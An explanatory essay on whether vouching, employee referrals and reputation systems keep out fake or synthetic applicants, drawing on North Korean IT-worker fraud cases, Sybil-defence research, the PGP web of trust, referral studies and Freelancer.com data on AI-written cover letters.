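Buying a vouch is quicker. In a recent US case that comes close to this, Erick Prince's staffing company, Taggcar, supplied American firms with "certified" IT workers between 2020 and 2024, though he knew they were outside the US and using false or stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* says that North Korean workers paid him $89,000. He and his co-conspirators cost the firms over $943,000 in salaries and more than $1 million in checking and repairing their systems. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

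People can also sell their connections without making any statement. In October 2026, the FBI warned that North Koreans were paying Americans for access to their professional networking accounts (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Such an account includes connections to real former colleagues and any recommendations they have written.

In the invented organisation, vouching let in 1,800 real people and only 2 of the 1,000 fakes. If 5% of the fakes can buy a vouch, 50 get in, and about 2.7% of the vouched entrants are fake. The table shows how the result changes with the number of fakes who apply and the number who can get a vouch.

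| Fakes who can get a vouch | Fakes among vouched entrants if 1 applicant in 10 is fake | Fakes among vouched entrants if half of applicants are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 17% | 8.6% | 46% |

If 5% of fakes can get a vouch, vouching does worse than the video interview did before deepfakes, when 1.2% of those admitted were fake. It still does better than the interview does with deepfakes, until about 17% of fakes can get a vouch. So even a fairly small market in vouches removes much of the protection.

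The size of that market depends on how much admission is worth. Someone who wants to post advertisements on a forum won't pay hundreds of dollars for a vouch, but someone after a salary of $100,000 might pay thousands. Vouching therefore gives less protection when fraudsters have more to gain.

### Lending a real identity

Three American men, one of them an active-duty soldier, let overseas IT workers, probably North Korean, apply for jobs under their names. According to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the workers wrote false work histories, and the men helped them get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Two of the men took the drug tests themselves, according to an earlier Justice Department announcement. Employers then sent laptops to the men's homes, and the men installed software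 that let the workers use the laptops from abroad while appearing to work in the United States.

No identity check described so far would reliably have stopped them. A trained agent following NIST's highest assurance level would have met a real American and taken the correct fingerprints. A personhood credential would have confirmed that he was one human being, and a childhood friend could have honestly vouched for his name. A former colleague might have raised doubts by asking when he had learned to program. When an identity is lent, a vouch is more useful if it describes the person's work than if it only confirms that the person exists.

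Meeting a candidate once is not enough either. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* warns that these workers increasingly use stand-ins for interviews and even for in-person contact. Greig reports that some now hand the work to freelancers, often in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, for a fraction of the salary. An employer would have to keep checking that the person doing the job is the person it interviewed.

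North Korean workers also use stolen identities, which a face check is more likely to catch. Fortune reports that they base their AI-made personas on identities they have bought or stolen. The published figures don't separate the two. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that the workers had infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, 220% more than the year before, according to Fortune (2025). In its next annual report, CrowdStrike (2026) said the activity of the group behind the scheme had doubled in a year. According to NDTV, the group accounted for 47% of the state-backed activity against technology firms that CrowdStrike recorded between April 2025 and May 2026. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and can count only those it learns of, so the figures are better evidence of growth than of the total.

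The US Treasury estimates that the schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Amazon said in 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, according to IT Pro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*. It said it had also found one who got through, but the number it did not find is unknown.

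### Whether penalties deter

Governments that accept vouches rely partly on the threat of punishment, and the cases of the identity lenders suggest how well that threat may work. The lenders took money to make a stranger look genuine, as someone selling a vouch would, though they were not formal vouchers. The amounts in the table come from the Justice Department, and the two probation sentences come from CyberScoop. The last column shows what each man received divided by what the court ordered him to forfeit.

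| Lender | Received at least | Ordered to forfeit | Sentence | Chance of capture above which the deal loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 | 12 months in prison | 27% |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | 3 years' probation, $2,000 fine | 1.1% |
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | 3 years' probation, $2,000 fine | 0.5% |

If Phagnasay cared only about money and knew the penalty, accepting made sense only if his chance of capture was below one in 200. He accepted, so he probably had no idea what he was risking. The prosecutor said the three were after what seemed to them "easy money". In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on punishment, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of capture deters crime far more than the severity of the sentence. An institution that wants penalties to work should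 therefore tell vouchers exactly what they risk and visibly check some of their vouches.

Organisers have received much longer prison sentences. Christina Chapman of Arizona got 102 months in July 2025 for helping to place workers at more than 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). HR Dive reports that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang got 108 and 92 months in April 2026 for a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities, got 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

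In the five months to May 2026, the Justice Department secured eight sentences against Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers. Greig reports that in September agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping a group of North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies. Recruitment apparently continues, and the FBI has seen the workers discuss where to find Americans under "financial stress".

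Penalties also raise the price of a false vouch. Someone who expects a 10% chance of losing $50,000 should want more than $5,000 to give one. But the buyers can afford to pay much more. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay together received about $59,000, less than 5% of the $1.28 million that employers paid in salaries under their names. The workers could have paid them ten times as much and still kept more than half. Penalties are more likely to stop people who gain little from each fake, such as spammers, than a state that wants salaries in foreign currency.

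### Renting out a credential

Lending someone an anonymous credential is much less risky than signing a form to vouch for them, because the signature gives prosecutors a name to trace. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, shows what can happen when the credential also earns money. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network's first three years.

Idena checked that each account belonged to a different human by making everyone solve puzzles at the same moment, every one to three weeks. Participants had two minutes to decide which arrangement of a few photographs told a story. Bots failed the puzzles during the study period, although today's models might pass. Hardly anyone could finish more than one set in the time. Those who passed earned tokens, usually worth about $14 a round.

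The network also discouraged people from selling accounts. It locked up 20% of everything an account earned, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. Suppose someone offers an account with $100 locked up for $60. The seller could take the $60, then withdraw the $100 and leave the buyer with nothing, so a sensible buyer would stay away.

But an operator could pay people to take part instead. These operators, whom the researchers call puppeteers, paid participants in local currency to keep turning up for the puzzles, held the secret keys and collected the tokens. Typical wages were $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where some puppeteers worked, so a puppeteer could pay well by local standards and keep most of the $14. One in Russia told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people, and one in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts.

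Idena had promised every person one vote and one reward, but by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of its accounts and almost half of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Idena had kept out invented people, but not real people who followed an operator's instructions and may not have known what they were signing up for.

The transaction records can't distinguish puppets from friends who chose to pool their accounts. The researchers relied partly on private messages and on altered versions of the software that hid the keys from users. But one of them founded Idena and two hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. Idena paid people to enrol and to keep renewing, which made renting accounts unusually profitable. A credential that earned its holder nothing would attract less renting, but only until some website made an account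 worth paying for.

Porcelli accepts that his system cannot detect renting, because a token that Alice sells looks exactly like one she lends to her own reading assistant. The buyer cannot betray her, so only the limit per person restrains her. If each person can appear only once a month on a site, Alice can sell her appearance there but cannot then use the site herself that month. A fraudster who wants 1,000 accounts must find 1,000 people like her, which is much harder than inventing 1,000 names but no harder than what Idena's puppeteers did. Small tasks can pay very little. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people were solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots for as little as a dollar per thousand.

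### How many fakes one bad link lets in

Since some vouchers will be fooled or bought, computer scientists have tried to limit the damage each one can do. They model a network in which each link means that two people trust each other. An attacker can easily invent any number of accounts and link them to one another. A link between a fake account and an honest person is harder to get, because the honest person has to be fooled or agree to sell it. So even a large number of fakes connects to the honest part of the network through only a few bad links.

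SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, uses this bottleneck. If Alice wants to know whether Bob is genuine, the software traces a path through the network from each of them, one link at a time, and accepts Bob if the paths cross. Each person has a fixed random table that matches every incoming link to an outgoing one, so paths that arrive over the same link follow the same route from there.

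In a network of n people, the paths are on the order of √n × log n steps long. For a million people, that is about 14,000 steps (1,000 × 14), and two honest paths that long almost always meet. A fake's path can meet Alice's only by crossing a bad link, unless hers has crossed one. Each person along the way keeps a list of the paths that arrive over each link, with one place for a path on its first step, one for a path on its second, and so on. With 14,000 places, roughly 14,000 fakes can get in through each bad link.

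SybilLimit, a successor from 2008, gives each person many short paths of about log n steps instead of one long path. It looks for matches only between the last links of the paths and limits how many accounts can get in through any one of them. This cuts the fakes per bad link to the order of log n, or about 14 for a million people. With 50 bad links, an attacker could get 700,000 fakes past SybilGuard but only 700 past SybilLimit. These figures ignore constant factors, and in the designers' simulations of a million users, the reduction was about 200-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

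The guarantees depend on bad links being rare. Again ignoring constants, SybilGuard's guarantee holds for a network of a million people only while there are well under about 70 bad links, and SybilLimit's only while there are well under about 70,000. Both systems also assume that a short random path can reach almost any part of the honest network. Tests on three real social networks in the SybilLimit paper supported this assumption, but later researchers were less sure.

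Viswanath and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010), found that such systems in effect look for the community around a trusted person, so they have trouble telling a cluster of fakes from an honest group with few outside ties. *Keep Your Friends Close* (Mohaisen, Hopper and Kim, 2011) found that the paths had to be much longer in networks of close trust, such as those of scientists who write papers together, than in online social networks, because close-knit communities are poorly connected to one another. The assumption therefore holds best in networks where a link signals the least trust.

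*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang et al., 2011) found that most fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, linked to ordinary users and hardly at all to one another, so they did not form a cluster. Users accepted about a quarter of the fakes' friend requests. To get SybilLimit to accept 10,000 fakes, an attacker would need about 700 bad links, which would take fewer than 3,000 requests at that rate. A vouch should be harder to get than an online friendship, but a system like SybilLimit works only if people treat it that way.

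### Why the PGP web of trust stayed small

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. To write to Bob privately, Alice needs his public key and has to be sure that it isn't an impostor's. Other users can sign Bob's key to confirm that it is his, and if Alice trusts one of the signers, she can accept the key without meeting Bob. Zimmermann expected these signatures to grow into a web of trust that needed no central authority.

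*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich et al., 2011) examined about 2.7 million keys on public servers and found that only about 45,000 belonged to the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other.

One reason was that the software was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Joining the web took more effort, since users usually met in person to compare identity documents and keys. Most people gained nothing from this unless the people they wrote to had done it too.

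In *People vs AI*, the cryptographer who posts as iang (2025) blames the word "trust", saying that nobody knew what it meant. A signature on Bob's key certified that the key was his. It didn't show whether he was honest, or whether he was careful about whose keys he signed, which is what a stranger at the far end of a chain most needs to know. Signers also had little to lose by being careless.

Vouching was also open to abuse, because anyone could sign anyone's key. In 2019 attackers attached well over 100,000 junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers, which made the keys unusable in common software. The makers of GnuPG, the most widely used free version of PGP, responded by making it ignore other people's signatures on keys from the public servers by default. This protected users but also cut them off from most of the remaining web of trust.

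iang thinks that a web of vouches can work if members have more to gain from honesty than from lying, and cites CAcert, a volunteer group that issued free certificates for websites and email. Its members checked one another's official documents in person, earned points before they could vouch for others, and agreed to let the group's own arbitrators settle disputes. iang says that CAcert solved the problem of lying across the whole internet, though he offers no figures and calls the group a shadow of its former self. The major browsers never accepted its certificates by default, so visitors to a member's website saw a security warning however carefully other members had checked its owner.

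## Do personal referrals identify better people?

CAcert's volunteers could confirm that a person existed and controlled a key, but an employer also wants to know whether that person will do the job well. Researchers know more about employee referrals than about any other kind of vouching, because personnel records often show who referred a worker, how well the worker did and how long they stayed.

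A referral might help the employer, or appear to, for four reasons. Each should leave a different pattern in the records.

| Reason | How it works | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | The referrer knows things about the candidate that a CV doesn't reveal | Referred workers start with higher pay or output, and the gap closes as the employer gets to know everyone |
| A stake for the referrer | The referrer gains or loses money or standing depending on how the recruit does | Referrers choose better, or recruits work harder, when more depends on the result |
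| Support after hiring | A friend at work trains the newcomer and makes the job more pleasant | Referred workers do better while the friend is there and worse after the friend leaves |
| Favouritism | The referrer wants to do a friend a favour | Referred people get hired more often but perform worse on average |

A referrer's knowledge of the newcomer and stake in the outcome might also help an institution keep out synthetic identities. The referrer's support begins only after the newcomer is admitted, so it doesn't help with screening, and favouritism makes any referral less valuable.

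### Evidence from call centres

*Social Capital at Work* (Fernandez, Castilla and Moore, 1998; published as a journal article in 2000) used a bank's own figures for screening, hiring and training costs to find where referrals saved money at its credit card phone centre. The savings came from screening, because referred applicants were already better suited to the job when they applied. There was very little evidence that the bank also gained from more accurate matches between people and jobs. For a newsroom that receives 400 applications in twelve hours, cheaper screening may be the main attraction of referrals, even if the people it hires turn out no better.

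In a study published in 2005, Castilla also looked at what happened after hiring. He told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that referred call-centre workers were clearly more productive at first than other workers with similar experience. Glassdoor, a jobs website, writes in its summary of the study that the two groups were practically the same in courtesy and accuracy, and that their performance converged over time.

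Castilla also found that when a referrer left, the person they had referred performed worse and was more likely to leave too, even after a long time at the company. Better information at hiring can't explain the decline, because what the referrer knew then doesn't change when they leave. The friend may have missed the referrer's help and companionship, or may have been working harder because the referrer was watching.

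Referrers also seem to benefit from having a friend at work. Pieper, Trevor and colleagues (2017), in *Referral Hire Presence Implications for Referrer Turnover and Job Performance*, analysed two years of weekly records for 2,039 employees of an American call centre, 265 of whom had referred somebody. Referrers performed better and were less likely to quit while the person they had referred was working there.

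### Nine firms and one financial company

Call-centre work is tedious and many people leave, so having a friend at work may matter more there than elsewhere. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) covers nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred workers had much the same skills as others and were about as productive on most measures. But referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, referred high-technology employees produced more patents, and referred workers overall were less likely to quit. Pieper and colleagues cite the study's estimate that referred workers brought in 21% to 39% higher profits. Most of that advantage came from lower turnover and lower recruitment costs.

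In *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?*, Brown, Setren and Topa (2014) studied records from one American financial services company with between 2,000 and 5,000 employees. Referred candidates made up 6% of its 62,127 applicants but 29% of its 340 hires, so they were about six times as likely as other applicants to be hired. This alone doesn't show that they were better, since favouritism would have the same effect.

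The researchers also followed 1,774 employees after they joined. Referred workers started on higher pay than comparable colleagues who had not been referred, and they left less often. Their pay advantage had disappeared by the third year, and from the fifth year they earned less. On average, the company promoted both groups at the same rate.

Referrals could produce this pattern by giving employers better information about applicants. Suppose an employer hires ten strangers at a salary of 100, without knowing that five are worth 120 to it and five are worth 80. After two years it knows which are which. It raises the better five to 120 and offers the others 80, so they leave for jobs paying 90. A referrer who could tell the two kinds apart would have sent only people worth 120, who would have started on 120 and stayed. The referred workers start with higher pay and leave less often, but after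 two years the remaining strangers earn just as much. If referred workers were simply more able in every respect, the pay gap would last.

The pay advantage was larger for workers whose referrers had joined the company fairly recently, which also counts against favouritism, because newer employees would usually have less influence over hiring. But the researchers do not claim that referrals caused any of these differences, because they could not control for everything else that distinguishes people who find jobs through friends. The equal promotion rates also fit poorly with the information account, which predicts that referred workers will suit their jobs better.

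*Referral-based Job Search Networks* (Dustmann, Glitz and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in records covering the whole workforce of one large German metropolitan area. Referred workers earned more and were less likely to leave, and both effects weakened the longer they stayed.

If referrals mainly provide information early, an employer can learn the same things by waiting a few years. A referral is then a convenience in ordinary hiring, but it may matter far more when an applicant could be an impostor, because an impostor can copy a database in the first week.

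### Hiring everybody who applied

Employers normally hire only some applicants, so a difference between referred and other employees may reflect how the employer chose them. Pallais and Sands avoided this problem by acting as the employer in an online labour market. They hired workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired every applicant, referred or not. *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, gives the sample as 1,266 workers in the Philippines and the United States.

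Referred workers performed better and were less likely to drop out. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, report three experiments that separate the possible reasons:

- One tested selection. Referred workers did better even in jobs for which nobody had referred them and where their referrer was absent, and their visible characteristics did not explain this.
- Another tested teamwork, and found that referred workers did particularly well when they worked directly with their own referrer.
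- The remaining experiment tested whether people work harder to avoid letting their referrer down. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, the participants tested an airline's website every other day for 12 days, and for some of them the researchers reduced the referrer's influence as far as they could. There was no evidence that referred workers made more effort because they thought it would affect their referrer.

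This is the best evidence that a referral can give an employer information that an application can't. The setting is also much like remote hiring, in which the employer never meets the worker. But the tasks were short and simple, and an employer filling a senior post would learn a good deal from its own interviews.

### A referral programme that produced few referrals

For *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2019), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues persuaded a large grocery chain in an Eastern European country to randomly assign referral programmes to its 238 stores. For 13 months, each store either had no programme, told staff they could refer people, or told them this and offered a bonus of €50, €90 or €120 per referral. The largest bonus was 40% of a cashier's monthly pay after tax. Staff received €15 when the person they referred started and the rest only if both still worked there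 five months later.

Referred workers were 45% less likely than comparable colleagues to leave in a given month, and 48% less likely during the first five months. Before the experiment, about half of new cashiers left within five months. At the lower rate, about 30% would. The difference is much larger than the 10% to 11% that Burks and colleagues found in call centres and trucking. It may partly reflect the bonus, since a friend would have lost money if the recruit left early. Referred workers were also absent 19% less often, but that could be chance.

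However, only 85 of the thousands of workers were referred hires. Stores that offered information but no money got no referrals. Even with the largest bonus, only 5% of new staff came through the programme, and surveys suggested that people didn't want to recommend such unattractive jobs to friends.

Yet the programme reduced turnover among all staff by about 15%, including in stores where nobody made a referral. About 95% of the money it saved came from workers who had not been referred. When Friebel and colleagues asked managers and cashiers why, the most popular explanation, chosen by 66% of managers and 50% of cashiers, was that staff liked having a say in hiring. A company that saw turnover fall after starting such a programme could easily credit its employees' judgement of character, even though most of the improvement had nothing to do with whom they recommended.

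The chain also recorded stock lost to theft, spoilage and other causes, the closest any of these studies comes to measuring honesty. These losses were 1.7% to 2.5% lower in stores with a referral programme, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few referred workers, we can tell almost nothing from the figures about whether they stole less.

### When referrers choose well

The size of the bonus affected the quality of the people referred. Where the bonus was €50, referred recruits were 85% less likely than other staff to leave in any given month, but they were only 40% less likely where it was €90 and 35% where it was €120. Suppose an employee would not recommend an unreliable friend for less than €60. A €50 bonus would bring in only friends the employee was happy to recommend anyway, but a €90 bonus would bring in the unreliable one too. The estimate for each bonus is based on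 a few dozen recruits at most, but the differences between the smallest bonus and the larger ones are statistically significant.

Castilla told Knowledge at Wharton that many employers feared staff would refer "anyone off the street" if the referral bonus was good. Some therefore paid a third of the bonus on hiring, another third after six months or a year, and the rest only if the recruit stayed longer. This gives the referrer a stake in how long the recruit stays, but not in how well they work.

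Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, tested whether people refer better workers when their own pay depends on the worker's performance. They paid people in Kolkata to do cognitive tasks in a temporary laboratory, then offered them money to recruit a friend or relative for the same tasks. Some were offered a fixed fee, and others an amount that depended on how well the recruit did. Able participants recruited better performers when their pay depended on it, but less able participants did not. Referrers apparently need both to know who is good and to have a reason to choose them. When the fee was fixed, obligations to family and friends gave people a reason to choose someone less suitable.

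An experiment in Addis Ababa by the economist Witte tested how those obligations affect referrals. He paid some referrers according to their recruit's work, and varied whether recruits could find out who had invited them and return the favour. When they could, referrers considered what they might get back, which lowered productivity and left out people with fewer connections.

Giving referrers a stake in how their recruits perform can work even if they are poor judges of talent. In *Why Do Firms Hire Using Referrals?*, Heath (2018) surveyed garment workers' households in Bangladesh and concluded that factories hold referrers responsible for their recruits. If a recruit does badly, the factory can pay the referrer less, so the recruit works hard to protect the referrer. Brown and colleagues explain that this leverage lets a factory hire people who look less qualified on paper. Heath's model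 also predicts that referred workers' pay will rise over time relative to others', whereas in the American financial company their pay advantage disappeared.

*Referrals*, a field experiment in consumer lending by Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, tested separately whether borrowers refer more reliable friends and whether they press those friends to repay. Borrowers could earn a bonus for referring a friend. The researchers promised some of them the bonus if the lender approved the friend's loan, and others only if the friend repaid it. After approval, they told some of the first group that the bonus would now depend on repayment, which gave these borrowers a reason to press friends they had chosen without that incentive. The pressure greatly improved repayment. There was no evidence that borrowers chose more reliable friends when the bonus depended on repayment from the start, but that estimate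 was imprecise.

Pressure works on people who don't want to hurt their referrer, but someone running a fake engineer's identity won't care if the referrer loses a bonus or a job, especially after paying for the referral. An institution worried about fakes therefore has to rely on referrers to choose carefully. The evidence that incentives improve their choices is weaker and applies mainly to able referrers.

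### Shopify's comparison

Scott Bonneau, head of recruiting at the e-commerce company Shopify, discussed its hiring results at a 2026 event held by Ashby, which sells recruiting software. According to Ashby's *Talent Trends*, Shopify compared people who had applied directly with those whom staff had referred or recruiters had approached. It found no statistical link between how people came to the company and how well they performed. Direct applicants were less likely to be hired but still made up the largest group of new staff.

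This is a company's own account, given at a software seller's event. Bonneau gave no figures for the comparison and didn't explain how Shopify measures performance. If it uses managers' ratings, these may favour people who already have friends in the company or be too coarse to show a difference.

Even if the finding is right, it covers only people who passed Shopify's screening. Suppose half of referred candidates are strong, compared with one in ten direct applicants. If the screening passes 90% of strong candidates and 10% of weak ones, it lets in 45 strong and 5 weak people from every 100 referred, and 9 of each from every 100 direct applicants. Strong people make up 90% of the referred staff but only 50% of the others, a difference the company would easily notice. If the screening passes only 1% of weak candidates, the shares are 99% and 91%, and the company might well find no difference.

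Shopify's result is therefore compatible with referrals being very informative about applicants, as long as its own tests can identify good applicants equally well. Or Shopify may go easier on referred candidates, which would let in more weak ones and hide their advantage. Good screening is the more interesting explanation for an institution choosing between vouching and better impersonal checks, because it would mean that Shopify can find able strangers without recommendations. But screening strangers takes recruiters' time, and Bonneau said résumés and work histories were rapidly losing their value as signals. Shopify now looks for other evidence of ability, such as public code or research, and gives candidates real business problems to solve with AI tools.

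### What carries over to fake applicants

All these studies compared real workers with other real workers, so they don't measure how many invented people tried to get in or how many a referral kept out. The worked example of vouching assumed that one fake in 500 could find somebody to vouch for it, but these studies don't show whether the true figure is closer to one in 50 or one in 5,000.

The disappointing results on ability matter less when vouching is used to check that someone exists, because a referrer needs much less insight to know that a friend is real. The less able participants in Kolkata couldn't pick out good performers, but the people they referred did come to the laboratory. Referrals may also work without any judgement by the referrer. Brown and colleagues describe a model by the economist James Montgomery in which able workers refer other able workers because people tend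 to know others like themselves. Similarly, most people's friends are real, so an honest employee will usually refer a real person.

That holds only when the referrer has actually met the candidate. The grocery chain asked referrers how they knew the candidate, for how long, and how often they met. The British rules on vouching include similar questions. An employer could ask these questions about every referral at almost no cost, and phone the referrer if the answers were vague.

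The best-supported benefit of referrals is that recruits stay longer, but this isn't evidence of honesty, because an impostor who wants the salary also has reason to stay. A referral bonus that depends on the recruit staying for five months would reward even someone who had sold the referral to an impostor.

Referrals also attract fraudsters when they make it much easier to get hired. During the experiment, the grocery chain hired 97% of the people its staff referred and about 20% of other applicants. This probably did little harm with cashiers, who had to turn up at a store every day, but if a company hired this way for remote jobs with access to its network, a referral would be well worth buying.

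Juniper Square, a software company whose head of recruiting spoke at the same event as Bonneau, vets referred candidates the same way as everyone else. It tells staff that a referral is someone they have worked with and whose work they can vouch for. Someone they merely like and think might fit is a "lead".

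## What employers and online marketplaces relied on once applications became cheap to fake

Most studies of referrals use data from before ChatGPT, so they can't show what employers do when they can no longer learn much from written applications. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short remote jobs, such as repairing a website, and freelancers around the world bid for them with a price and a letter. In April 2023 the company gave some of its paying members a button that wrote the letter for them, and its records show how employers behaved before and after.

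### Letters on Freelancer.com

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. It scored how closely the wording of each cover letter matched the job advertisement, giving extra weight to unusual words, so a letter that mentioned the client's particular software scored higher than one sent to every client. Before the button arrived, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

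Freelancers who used the letter-writing button sent much more closely tailored letters, and those who had written the most generic letters gained most. Three-quarters of the machine-written letters were sent within a minute, with little or no editing. Spence's signals fail in roughly this situation.

Employers responded within a month. On Freelancer.com, a callback means that the employer opens a private chat with a bidder. The link between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailored letters and job offers disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the letter-writing button, and tailoring lost 36% of its value even in letters from freelancers who hadn't used it, compared with 70% in machine-written letters. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by about half, and inexperienced employers by a little over a quarter.

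Employers also paid more attention to freelancers' past work. The site gives each freelancer a reputation score, based on the number and quality of their past reviews, and lists bids in order of that score. After the button arrived, the link between the score and callbacks grew by 22%, but the link between the score and job offers hardly changed.

These market-wide figures can't isolate the button's effect because they compare one period with another, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the button appeared. The order of the list may also explain part of the change, since an employer who stopped reading letters and started at the top would contact more freelancers with high scores even without considering reputation.

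For at least a few months, employers filled as many jobs as before, freelancers completed as many, and prices did not change. Cui and colleagues think work histories partly replaced the information that cover letters used to provide. They warn that people applying for a first job or a university place may have no such history.

### Who loses when letters stop working

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers a longer period on the same site, using about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded letters on nine points, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the advertisement, and the researchers marked down letters copied from earlier bids. They also measured the time each freelancer took between opening the advertisement and sending a bid.

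Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half on an application. Employers could learn something from even this small effort, because freelancers who took longer wrote better letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. When freelancers used the site's own AI tool, those who took longer sent letters that scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert expressed the value of a good letter, and of reputation scores, as the price cut that would improve a freelancer's chances by the same amount. They counted only the bids that employers seemed to have looked at.

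| Improvement of one standard deviation in | Equivalent price cut before ChatGPT | Equivalent price cut from March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | $26 | $15 |
| The reputation score | $28 | $46 |

A better reputation was worth about as much as a better letter before ChatGPT, and three times as much afterwards. These estimates are about who got the job, whereas Cui and colleagues found a change only in who got a conversation. The two studies may differ because Galdin and Silbert's second period is about a year later. Cui and colleagues also compared bids by the same freelancer, which removes most of the difference between well-known and unknown freelancers.

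Employers on Freelancer.com therefore moved towards recorded reputation rather than acquaintances. Over 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from people who had never worked for that employer. But few employers had acquaintances to turn to. Someone in Ohio who needs a $100 website repair probably knows nobody who could vouch for a programmer in Lahore. The evidence shows that ratings can replace cover letters when the letters are no longer useful, but not that employers would prefer ratings to a friend's recommendation if they could have either.

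Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT to estimate who loses when cover letters stop being informative. Their model resembles Spence's, except that letters reveal ability only imperfectly. When they simulated the same market without informative letters, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

An invented example shows why. An able programmer bids $140 for a job and a weaker one bids $110, but the able programmer's work is worth $50 more to the employer. With informative letters, the employer picks the able programmer and is $20 better off. Without them, the two look alike and the cheaper one gets the job. The able programmer can't always cut the price, because in the researchers' estimates able people tend to have higher costs. In the simulation, average pay fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing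 overall, since they got weaker work but paid less for it.

Reputation did little to prevent this in the model, because it and the other visible traits explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. That estimate may understate how much reputation reveals, because Galdin and Silbert inferred ability partly from the effort freelancers put into their bids, which is the kind of ability that letters used to reveal. In the same data, freelancers with higher reputation scores were more likely to earn five stars on their next job, both before and after ChatGPT.

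The simulation also removes letters entirely, whereas real employers still gave them some weight in 2024. It predicts that price will matter more, but the share of jobs that went to a lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%. Some fall was likely anyway, because the average job attracted 63 bids in the later period, up from 29, which lowered each bidder's chances.

More of those bids came from people with no record on the site. Freelancers who had never been hired there sent fewer than 4 bids per job before ChatGPT and about 13 afterwards. This increase came just as employers began to rely on past reviews, which these freelancers didn't have.

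### How reputation systems work

Gossip warned New York's diamond merchants about cheats, and a reputation system does the same for buyers in a large market. A seller who cheats one customer gets a bad mark that the next can see. The buyers don't need to know one another because the marketplace keeps the record.

In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues measured what such a record is worth on eBay. An established seller of vintage postcards offered matched lots, some under the usual well-rated name and others under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name. In a second test, one or two bad ratings did not reduce what buyers would pay a new seller, perhaps because buyers already expected little of sellers with hardly any history.

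While building a record, a new seller gives up about $160 on 100 lots that would fetch $20 each under an established name. An honest seller earns this back later through better prices. But a fraudster who plans to collect $5,000 and send nothing can accept the same loss, much as Jia Tan earned trust before attacking xz. A good record deters cheating only while the seller has more to gain from future sales than from one large theft.

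Resnick and the economist Eric Friedman had explained in 2001 why newcomers start at a disadvantage. On most sites, a seller with a bad record can abandon it and open a new account. Buyers can't tell that seller from an honest beginner, so they distrust everyone without a history. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary issue each person only one name per site, without being able to connect it to the person's names elsewhere. The per-site numbers in personhood credentials are very similar. If a marketplace allowed one account per credential, a seller with no record there would really be new, and buyers could trust new sellers more.

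A worker with no reviews still needs a first employer. The economist Amanda Pallais tested how much the first review matters by hiring 952 randomly chosen applicants for data-entry work in an online marketplace and reviewing them publicly. They found more work afterwards than similar applicants she had not hired. The first employer pays to find out whether a newcomer is any good, and later employers benefit without paying. An employer who thinks only of one job will therefore usually prefer somebody with reviews, and too few newcomers will get a chance. A marketplace could pay for the first jobs itself, which would be cheaper than having every employer test every stranger.

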